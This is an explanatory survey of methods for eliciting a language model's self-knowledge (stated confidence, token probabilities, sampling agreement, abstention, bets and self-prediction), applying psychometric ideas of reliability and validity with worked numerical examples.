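# Do different ways of eliciting a language model's self-knowledge measure the same thing?

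## What the methods claim to measure, and why agreement matters

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Its self-knowledge is the accurate information it can give about itself, such as whether an answer it has just written is right, or how it would behave in some situation. Developers want this information so that software can send doubtful answers to a person or run a search. Self-knowledge can't be read directly off a model, so researchers have devised several elicitation methods, which are ways of getting a self-knowledge score out of a model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) points out that studies frequently treat the resulting scores as interchangeable.

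Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*, and it answers "Mary Ann Evans". Asked in a second prompt how sure it is, the model answers 95%, but its output distribution gave those words a probability of only 20%. The model also declines a bet in which it gains one point if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, although at 95% the bet would be worth 0.85 points on average. Which of these measures shows what the model knows about itself?

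The example is invented, but Ghosh and colleagues found much the same conflict in five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. These models stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. Under a scoring rule of +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, they passed on 26.8% of those same questions. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that acted on a stated confidence of 90 would never have passed.

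### The elicitation methods

Stated confidence is the most direct measure. Researchers ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, or for a label such as "fairly confident". Anyone who can chat with a model can collect it, including from the many commercial models that expose only their text.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, pointed out that this number reflects uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, and that a claim with many paraphrases may get a low probability in each. For example, Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot, so a model could put 20% on one name and 78% on the other with hardly any doubt about who the author is. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this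 problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and recording the probability of "True", which they called P(True).

Sampling agreement also accounts for paraphrase. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers mean the same thing. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a perfect score.

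Abstention lets the model decline to answer or withdraw an answer. Each question shows only whether the model abstains, and that decision depends on how cautious training has made it as well as on its chance of being right. Bets add explicit payoffs, which set the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. By varying the payoffs, a researcher can estimate the confidence implied by the model's choices.

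To test self-prediction, a researcher describes a situation, asks the model what it will answer or do there, then puts it in that situation and compares its behaviour with the prediction. The test doesn't require a correct answer.

### Four things a score might be about

Most confidence research is about whether a particular answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a question about the world, because whether George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, for example, doesn't depend on the model that produced the answer.

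"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also examines whether a model can predict if it could answer a question it has not yet attempted. The paper treats this as a question about the model, since different models know different things. Models were trained to output a second score, P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, 30 answers were sampled from the model, which was then trained to predict the share that were correct.

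These two targets can give quite different results in one model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence before attempting each question and again after answering it. On mathematics, Sonnet's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 before answering and 0.791 after. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On logic puzzles, the advance score was higher, at 0.767 against 0.695, though the error margins overlap. The gap in mathematics is weak grounds for faulting the advance score, because the later prompt included a worked answer that the model could inspect.

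A score can also measure how well a model predicts its own behaviour. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even after the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists this experiment separately from work on models' knowledge of their own answers.

The most demanding thing to measure is a model's knowledge of what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capitals, into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and position. Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. The report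 must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state as its own before reporting it, but the experiments offer only indirect evidence for this last condition.

A confidence score can be accurate and still meet almost none of these conditions. For example, a model might give low confidence to every long multiplication because its training text shows people getting them wrong. Its reports would often be accurate, but they would be the same even when a particular calculation had gone well, so they don't depend on the state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a similarly strict bar by requiring a model's answers about language to predict its own string probabilities better than a nearly identical model would.

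A disagreement between two scores is evidence against one of them only if both are meant to measure the same thing. A model that gives itself a 40% chance before attempting a problem and 95% after solving it has not contradicted itself, because it may solve 40% of such problems and recognise a correct solution when it has one. A model could also predict its own refusals perfectly while misjudging which of the dates it gives are wrong. In the *Middlemarch* case, the stated 95% and the declined bet both concern whether one answer is correct, so at least one of them is a poor guide to that, unless the model declined for another reason, such as training that discourages gambling. The 20% partly reflects a choice between two names for the same author, so it is evidence against the stated 95% only if the combined probability of all the author's names is also low.

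### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Nobody can observe honesty or intelligence directly, so psychologists infer such qualities, called constructs, from test scores. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how to check that inference.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. The two therefore differ only in degree. Rewording a confidence prompt tests something close to reliability. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its bets is closer to a test of validity, and agreement between the two measures would be evidence of convergent validity.

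Agreement between measures can mislead, because every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske therefore also asked for discriminant validity, which means that a measure should not agree equally well with measures of something else. One of their examples came from data on schoolchildren published by Kelley and Krey in 1934. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test scored the same traits. The classmates' courtesy ratings correlated .74 with their honesty ratings, but only .13 with courtesy on the word test. If both methods had captured courtesy, the two courtesy scores should have had the higher correlation. Children probably gave well-liked classmates high marks for everything. Agreement that comes from how the scores were collected is called a method effect. The word test's courtesy score was also unreliable,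 with a reliability of only .28, but its correlation with the classmates' ratings could still have reached about .48 if the two methods had measured the same trait.

A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. In the 1930s, R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence". In the part of his data that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, three of the test's subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but one of the three, on recognising mental states, correlated at .47 with a vocabulary test. That subtest seemed to measure something closer to vocabulary than to a separate social ability.

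A language model's confidence score would fail as a measure of self-knowledge if it tracked how hard a question looks to everyone as closely as it tracked the model's own success. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour. The descriptions had high split-half reliability (0.8 to 0.95), but they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them.

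### Calibration and discrimination

When a score is meant to predict whether a model's answers are right, researchers can check it by grading the answers. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, then states 60% on the other five and gets three right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size, so here it is 0.05. AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, for 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie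 as half gives an AUROC of 13/21, or about 0.62.

A forecaster who knows only that the overall success rate is 70%, and states 70% every time, has an ECE of zero, which is better than the model's. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the forecaster's scores don't help find the three wrong answers. Conversely, a model that states 99% on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but is highly overconfident.

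Real models do come close to the uninformative forecaster. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence on all of them. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence gave no information about which answers were right. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem. On the 842 questions where they could compare methods, recalibrated stated confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), mainly because it stayed near the average success rate. Sampling agreement did twice as well on resolution, a measure of how far a score sorts questions into groups with different success rates. ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare, because authors group the answers differently and some square the gaps.

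Two methods can score well on both measures without measuring the same thing. Suppose a model gets eight of twelve questions right. One method gives low confidence to two of the four wrong answers and high confidence to everything else. A second method does the same with the other two wrong answers. Each method has an AUROC of 0.75, so they look equivalent by that measure, but they never give low confidence to the same question, and their scores have a correlation of −0.2. Testing convergent validity therefore requires comparing the methods' scores directly on the same questions.

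### Early verdicts on the best method

Between 2022 and 2024, several studies ranked the methods by how well they tracked correctness, and the rankings conflict. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other arithmetic. They scored it by mean squared error, also known as the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. On questions with several correct answers, stated confidence had a lower error than token probability (22.0 versus 37.4). On multiplication and division it had a higher error (15.5 versus 10.4) and did no better than giving the same confidence for every question.

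Kadavath and colleagues were more optimistic about token probabilities. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. Most of these models were trained only to predict text. Versions trained further with human feedback (RLHF, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant) looked badly overconfident, but a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities largely corrected this.

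Because commercial assistants had all been through such training, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested stated confidence instead of token probabilities. Stated confidence often cut ECE by half. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the error fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Companies did not generally release token probabilities, however, so the team estimated them from ten sampled answers, which makes the baseline a form of sampling agreement. On the same trivia questions, that baseline ranked answers by reliability slightly better, scoring 0.950 against 0.937 on a measure of accuracy as the model answers more of the questions.

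Xiong and colleagues favored sampling several answers over asking a model to state its confidence. Stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100%, and even GPT-4's had an average AUROC of only 0.627. With GPT-3.5, replacing one stated confidence with agreement among five answers raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and from 0.548 to 0.927 on school mathematics. Methods with access to the model's internals did slightly better than stated confidence (0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison), and no method was consistently best.

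Some of this conflict comes from the choice of questions. Tian's team used factual questions, while Xiong's largest gain was in arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The studies also used different models and metrics. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, attribute part of the disagreement over whether models know their own limits to differences in method. A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no consensus on what "metacognition" means for a language model. Some papers use the word for a model's confidence in its answers, and others use it for little more than revising a draft.

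## How to take each measurement on the same questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model which town hosted the first Winter Olympics, and it correctly answers "Chamonix", the French resort that held the Games in 1924. This invented example, with invented numbers, is enough to work through each elicitation method by hand.

The researcher first saves the model's answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require the stated confidence, the token probability and the right-or-wrong label to refer to the same answer to the same question. This rule is easy to break by accident, because datasets come with reference answers, and a program may read the token probability of the reference answer when the model wrote something else. When Kim and Kang did this deliberately with five open models, the average token probability fell by 0.458.

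Every method also needs the same grading. A string-matching program might mark "the Chamonix valley" wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a string-matching program on 83.8%.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence requires a scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked for a whole number between two limits and told the model that the lower limit meant no confidence and the upper limit meant absolute certainty. They converted each reply c to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (c − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits.

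If the model replies 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 100, its score is 0.90. On a scale from 60 to 100, the same 90 would score 0.75, and a model that adapted to the new limits would reply 96 to keep its score at 0.90. Dai and Wang found little such adaptation. When they raised the lower limit to 60, the replies stayed clustered near the top.

The usual problem with this method, even on the standard 0 to 100 scale, is that replies cluster on a few numbers. The six main models in the study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. With so many ties, the score can't separate most right answers from most wrong ones. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model. LLaMA-4-Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89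 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how much of the available information the confidence captures, where 1 is all of it. These gains are modest, but changing the scale takes no extra work.

A model can also report its confidence with verbal labels instead of numbers. The researcher assigns each label a range and scores it at the midpoint, so a label for "80% to 90%" counts as 0.85. Kumaran (2026) collected both a number from 0 to 100 and one of ten labels in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B gave the number 100 more than 98% of the time. This made its numeric scores useless, but its labels still varied enough to analyse.

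The researcher must also decide whether to ask for the confidence with the answer or afterwards. Asking for both in one reply takes less computation, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, cite evidence that it can alter a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy in mathematics. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, avoided this problem by generating the reasoning and answer first, then adding a confidence request about 20 tokens long. Asking afterwards is better for comparing methods, because they can all use the same saved answer.

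### Token probability

Suppose the model writes "Chamonix" as three tokens, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product, 0.513, is the probability that the model writes exactly this string. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, which for n tokens is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Here it is the cube root of 0.513, or 0.80. Each probability should come from the prompt that produced the answer, since the model can assign the same words a very different probability after another prompt.

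The geometric mean can rank answers from more to less likely, but it isn't the probability that an answer is right. Suppose the model could also have written "St. Moritz", in four tokens with probabilities of 0.12, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. The geometric mean for that answer is 0.58. Only one of the two towns can be the right answer, yet their scores add up to 1.38. Before comparing the score with a betting threshold, the researcher has to recalibrate it by using graded questions to find how often answers with a given score are right.

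Other ways of combining the token probabilities give other results. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the lowest probability of any answer token, which is 0.60 for "Chamonix", because one wrong digit makes a whole number wrong and an average can hide one doubtful digit among several certain ones. Papers also use the same name for different quantities. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) includes a "sequence probability" score for whether a model knows an answer, but computes it from the tokens of the question. That score measures how familiar the question's wording is to the model and gives no information about any particular answer.

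The typical failure is the one in the *Middlemarch* case, where uncertainty about wording lowers the score. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives a real example from a puzzle about players swapping positions. The model gave "After" a probability of 0.222 and "Now" a probability of 0.173 as the first word of a sentence, although either word could introduce the same conclusion.

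Multiple-choice questions remove this problem because the answer is a single letter. If the model gives a probability of 0.72 to A (Chamonix), 0.18 to B (St. Moritz), 0.04 to C and 0.02 to D, the researcher divides 0.72 by the total of 0.96 and gets 0.75. Kumaran also adjusted the spread of these probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind them by a constant chosen on separate questions. A constant of 2 would lower 0.75 to 0.53. However, a model may recognise Chamonix in a list but be unable to recall it unprompted. The 0.75 therefore applies only to the multiple-choice answer, and comparing it with a stated confidence in the open answer would break the same-answer rule.

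P(True), in which the model judges its own saved answer, works for open questions as well. Its formula is

P(True) = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")).

Models can favour whichever option comes first, so Moon asked twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the scores. If "true" gets a probability of 0.76 and "false" gets 0.19 in one order, the score is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.19) = 0.80. If they get 0.57 and 0.38 in the other order, the score is 0.60, and the average is 0.70. P(True) also needs recalibration before you can read it as the probability of being right. Its advantage over stated confidence is that it varies smoothly. It distinguishes a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.70 from one that gives it 0.99, although both would reply "true".

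### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

For sampling agreement, ten new replies to the question might be "Chamonix" four times, "Chamonix, France" twice, "Chamonix-Mont-Blanc" once, "St. Moritz" twice and "Lake Placid" once. Seven replies name the same town as the saved answer, so the agreement rate is 0.70, even though only four match it exactly.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) defines agreement as the share of replies that match the most common reply, rather than the saved answer. The two definitions give the same number when the saved answer is also the most common one. If the saved answer were "St. Moritz", the most common reply would still have a share of 0.70, but only 0.20 of the replies would match the saved answer. Only the 0.20 can be compared fairly with other scores for "St. Moritz".

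Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of replies. As Welch and colleagues describe it, a second model sorts the replies into groups with the same meaning, and the researcher computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ,

where qₖ is the share of replies in group k. The shares here are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping by meaning, the three ways of naming Chamonix would count as different answers, and the entropy would rise to 1.47.

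Semantic entropy doesn't fit the same-answer rule well because it describes the question rather than a particular answer. Its value is 0.80 whether the saved answer is Chamonix or St. Moritz. Such a score can identify hard questions but can't help decide which of two answers to the same question is right. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether scores can make this distinction by pairing right and wrong answers that a model had given to the same question. P(True) was higher for the right answer in 62.3% of pairs, and a stated confidence from 0 to 100 was higher in 56.1%. Both scores might seem much better at separating right answers from wrong ones when easy and hard questions are mixed.

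Sampling can give a consistent mistake a high score, and it is also noisy when the sample is small. If a model's true rate of answering "Chamonix" were 0.70, ten samples would contain five or fewer such answers about 15% of the time. The agreement rate also depends on the amount of randomness in the output. With no randomness, every reply is normally identical and the agreement rate is 1.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

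Reasoning models write a long chain of working, called a trace, before they give a final answer. This makes the probability of the final answer much less informative. Suppose the model in the Winter Olympics example reasons first, and we run it ten times. Seven traces end with "so it was Chamonix", two with St. Moritz and one with Lake Placid. In every run the final answer repeats the trace's conclusion with a probability of 0.99, so the score is the same for right and wrong answers.

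The model's uncertainty lay in which trace it would write. The total probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace),

where the sum runs over all possible traces. The final tokens supply only the last factor, and only for one trace. Adding up the seven runs that reach Chamonix gives 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69.

Welch and colleagues measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They scored each method by how well it ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is a perfect ranking. On visual mathematics problems, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the score for the token probability of its answer fell from 0.432 to 0.219. In a version of the model trained to reason, that score was 0.011. The score for sampling agreement, which generates the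 whole reasoning trace again for each sample, rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when the model reasoned.

To test the cause, they took 3,900 image questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, and masked every mention. The final answer stayed the same, but the score for its token probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that token probabilities after reasoning partly measure whether the answer matches the trace. The evidence from the mathematics problems is less clear, because random masking did a lot of damage there.

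Scoring the whole trace doesn't solve the problem, because averaging can hide the uncertain steps. If 490 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and ten uncertain ones have 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.97. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) warns of this, although it also finds that trace averages carry some information about correctness. When Li and colleagues tested such whole-trace scores in eight open models on text-only mathematics, the average ECE was between 0.33 and 0.42. For a reasoning model, repeated sampling of complete traces is therefore the safer measure of its uncertainty about the question.

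### Abstention under a scoring rule

To turn abstention into a measure of confidence, the researcher states a scoring rule: +1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

A pass scores zero, so a model that maximises its expected score answers when p(1 + c) is greater than c, which means when

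p > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 2, the threshold is 2/3. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99.

The choice between answering and abstaining can be scored in other ways. Moon's prompts state a threshold t and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right, p, exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, −t and 0, which is Moon's rule with t subtracted from every score. Dividing those scores by 1 − t gives +1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. The best choice is the same under all three rules, but a model given only the penalty has to work out the threshold, and a poor decision may then come from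 poor arithmetic.

If the model answers the Olympics question at c = 2, we learn only that its implied probability is above 0.67. Repeating the question with different penalties narrows the range. A model that answers at penalties of 1, 1.5 and 2 but passes at 3 and 9 has an implied probability between 0.67 and 0.75.

Another approach uses many questions to find the confidence at which a model starts to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a logistic curve that predicts abstention from confidence and question difficulty. Suppose that for a question of average difficulty, the fitted log-odds of abstaining are 6 − 10 × confidence. At a confidence of 0.60, the log-odds are zero, so the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If the stated penalty was 2, the model answers slightly too readily, because its threshold should have been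 0.67.

Abstention also makes the same-answer rule hard to apply, because a model that abstains gives no answer to compare. Moon collected the answers with a separate prompt that forbade abstention, and then had to check whether the model gave the same answer under both prompts. Kumaran instead showed the model its saved answer and asked whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". This keeps the answer fixed, but it measures the decision to give a finished answer, which may differ from the decision to attempt one.

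The main risk is that abstention depends on how the option to abstain is worded. Moon found that naming an "I abstain" reply mattered far more than the threshold. A researcher can check for this by changing only the penalty. A model whose belief stays the same should never abstain at a low penalty and then answer the same question at a higher one.

### Bets and switch points

A bet on the saved answer wins r points if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Its expected value is pr − (1 − p), or p(r + 1) − 1, which is positive when

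p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 0.5 the threshold is again 2/3, because the bet is the same gamble as answering under a penalty of 2, with both payoffs halved. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a general formula that covers both cases. If a is the loss from acting wrongly and b is the loss from failing to act when acting would have been right, the threshold is a/(a + b). The scoring rule has a = c and b = 1, and the bet has a = 1 and b = r.

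A series of bets with falling winnings gives a switch point, where the model stops accepting. These are the choices the Olympics model might make:

| Threshold | Penalty c | Choice under the scoring rule | Winnings r | Choice on the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | answers | 1 | accepts |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | answers | 0.67 | accepts |
| 0.67 | 2 | answers | 0.50 | declines |
| 0.75 | 3 | passes | 0.33 | declines |
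| 0.90 | 9 | passes | 0.11 | declines |

The bets imply a probability between 0.60 and 0.67, with a midpoint of about 0.63. The scoring rule implies one between 0.67 and 0.75, with a midpoint of 0.71. A consistent maximiser would have made the same choice in each row, so the disagreement at 0.67 is either noise or an effect of the presentation. Both ranges are well below the stated confidence of 0.90.

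These calculations assume that the model values every point equally. Someone who dislikes risk turns down some favourable bets and therefore seems less confident than they are. Economists can avoid this problem by using "matching probabilities", which *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes. The person chooses between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize with a known probability, so only the chance of winning should matter. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applied this method to people's confidence in their own guesses. In each of 101 rows, participants could keep their guess or take a stated chance of winning $3, which rose from 0% to 100% over the rows. If a model keeps its answer "Chamonix" when offered a 65% chance of the prize but gives it up for a 70% chance, its implied probability of being right is between 65% and 70%.

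To save time, that study asked people only for the row where they would switch. Asking a model the same way would leave it no chance to make inconsistent choices, which are a common sign of trouble. For example, a model might accept winnings of 0.5 but refuse the better offer of 0.67, and no single probability is consistent with both choices. The researcher should therefore present each offer separately and report how often such reversals occur.

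The model can also choose how much to stake. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), judgments backed by larger stakes of a fictional currency tended to be more accurate. Stakes can rank answers, but converting them into probabilities requires an assumption about the model's attitude to risk. For example, a bettor that cared only about expected winnings would put everything on any favourable bet, whether its chance of winning was 55% or 95%.

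### Self-prediction

A self-prediction test needs separate contexts for the forecast and the behaviour. "If someone asked you which town hosted the first Winter Olympics, what would you say?" is a poor forecast question, because the model can answer the question about the Olympics and report the result. Asking how many of ten replies would name Chamonix is more informative, because knowing the answer doesn't settle the count. If the model predicts nine and seven of the ten replies sampled earlier named Chamonix, its error is 0.2.

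Accuracy alone can make self-prediction look impressive when the behaviour is nearly always the same. Imagine a model that predicts whether it will answer or pass on 100 questions with a penalty of 3, and then answers 85 of them. Someone who predicted "it will answer" every time would be right 85 times. If the model is right 88 times, its improvement over that baseline is

(0.88 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.20.

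The model therefore made a fifth fewer errors than the baseline. A more demanding baseline is another model that has seen records of the first model's choices. If the other model is right 87 times, the first model's advantage is a single question. Steyvers and Peters note that some researchers read a model's advantage in predicting itself as a sign of privileged access, meaning better access to its own states than an outsider has. An advantage of one question in 100 would be very weak evidence of such access.

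Random behaviour also limits the best possible score. If the model names Chamonix in 70% of its replies, even a perfect forecaster can predict a single reply correctly only 70% of the time. Comparing predicted rates with observed rates avoids penalising the model for this randomness.

### Keeping contexts separate and timing fixed

If a model writes "90%" and the next prompt offers it a bet, it can use that number to choose. Agreement between the two scores would then show only that the model can use its earlier text. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) collects the stated probability and the action in separate contexts. Yamin and colleagues also separated them, and averaged five stated probabilities from prompts that didn't mention payoffs. They then asked for a second probability alongside each decision, which let them distinguish a model whose belief changed when payoffs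 were mentioned from one that kept its belief but chose badly.

When each measurement is taken in a separate context, the researcher often has to show the model its answer again. The prompt can present an answer such as "Chamonix" as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests both. The researcher should make the same choice for every method, because models tend to be more confident in an answer when the prompt attributes it to them.

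Timing matters because the model has different information before and after it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before any reasoning, which estimates P(correct | question), from confidence afterwards, which estimates P(correct | question, trace, answer). For a fully consistent model, the confidence before reasoning equals the average of the confidence afterwards over everything it might write, weighted by probability. Suppose the model names Chamonix 70% of the time, with 90% confidence afterwards, and another town 30% of the time, with 30% confidence afterwards. Its confidence before reasoning should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

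Confidence stated before answering and P(True) for a finished answer differ in both method and timing, so comparing them mixes the two effects. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found that later confidence was better in nearly all the settings tested, usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains in mathematics.

When testing a reasoning model, the researcher should save the trace along with the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared 16 confidence scores for one fixed solution with 16 scores that each followed a fresh attempt at the same question. The scores varied somewhat for the fixed solution and noticeably more across fresh attempts. Kumaran showed reasoning models their saved trace as well as their answer before asking them to commit or abstain. If one method shows the trace and another leaves it out, the two scores for the same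 answer are based on different evidence.

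## Checking that each measure agrees with itself

Most benchmarks collect stated confidence with a single prompt, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, so they can't show how much a score would change on a second attempt. Suppose a model gives its Chamonix answer 90% in one call and 60% in the next, and its other scores vary as much. Those scores will correlate poorly with the model's bets even if both methods measure the same belief, because random error doesn't correlate with anything. A measure's reliability therefore limits how strongly it can correlate with any other measure, although researchers can partly correct for this.

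A researcher can check a measure's reliability by repeating the request, rewording it, changing the scale, changing the surrounding text, and counting how many different values the measure produces. The same-answer rule applies to all these checks.

### Repeating the measurement

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation (ICC) for repeated measurements. For confidence in a set of answers, it is

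ICC = variance between answers / total variance.

The total variance includes random error and any shift that moves all the scores together. Such shifts don't affect an ordinary correlation. If a model scores three answers 60, 70 and 80 in one run and 80, 90 and 100 in the next, the ordinary correlation is 1. The variance between answers is 100 and the shift adds 200, so the ICC is 100/300, or 0.33.

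Reliability can vary a lot within one model. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked for confidence repeatedly and measured how much the replies to each question varied. For Claude, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on one benchmark and 0.127 on another. Adding stated confidence to an existing score raised AUROC by 0.112 on the first benchmark and by 0.006 on the second. The study covers only six pairs of model and benchmark, but this is what one would expect if noise were hiding the useful information in stated confidence.

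Averaging reduces random error. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k measurements has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single measurement has a reliability of r = 0.55, the average of five has a reliability of 0.86 and the average of twenty has 0.96. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied language models as judges of other models' answers, found that repeats beyond about 20 added little. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) recommends interpreting the reliability of one run separately from that of an average, because software that asks only once gets the lower reliability.

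Averaging over questions has a similar effect. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined 50 models' answers to questionnaires in which some items appeared twice. For three items with identical prompts, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. When each model's answers were averaged over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the averages correlated at 0.915 between them. A confidence measure could likewise be too noisy to show which answers a model has low confidence in, but good enough to show that one model is more confident than another. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on two samples of exam questions, and the AUROC of their stated confidence correlated at 0.88 between the samples.

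### Changing the text before the answer

Token probability has no random error of this kind, since reading it twice after the same text gives practically the same number. But it can change when the text before the answer changes. Kim and Kang measured this in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 model-dataset pairs with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

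They first prompted the model for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, they then measured the token probability of that same answer after a bare question and after the original prompt.

Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, barely better than chance, and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it was the better method after the bare question and the worse one after the original prompt. The gap between the methods changed by 0.189 on average, more than its average size after the bare question (0.145). The better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting a change only where the 95% intervals supported a winner both times.

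Calibration was just as unstable. The gap in ECE, originally 0.304, shifted by 0.287, and which method was better again changed in 8 settings. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen with one prompt would not work with the other.

To find the cause, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in stages and put either "Answer:" or "Guess:" immediately before the saved answer. These are the average AUROCs of token probability:

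| Prompt | After "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short answer | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

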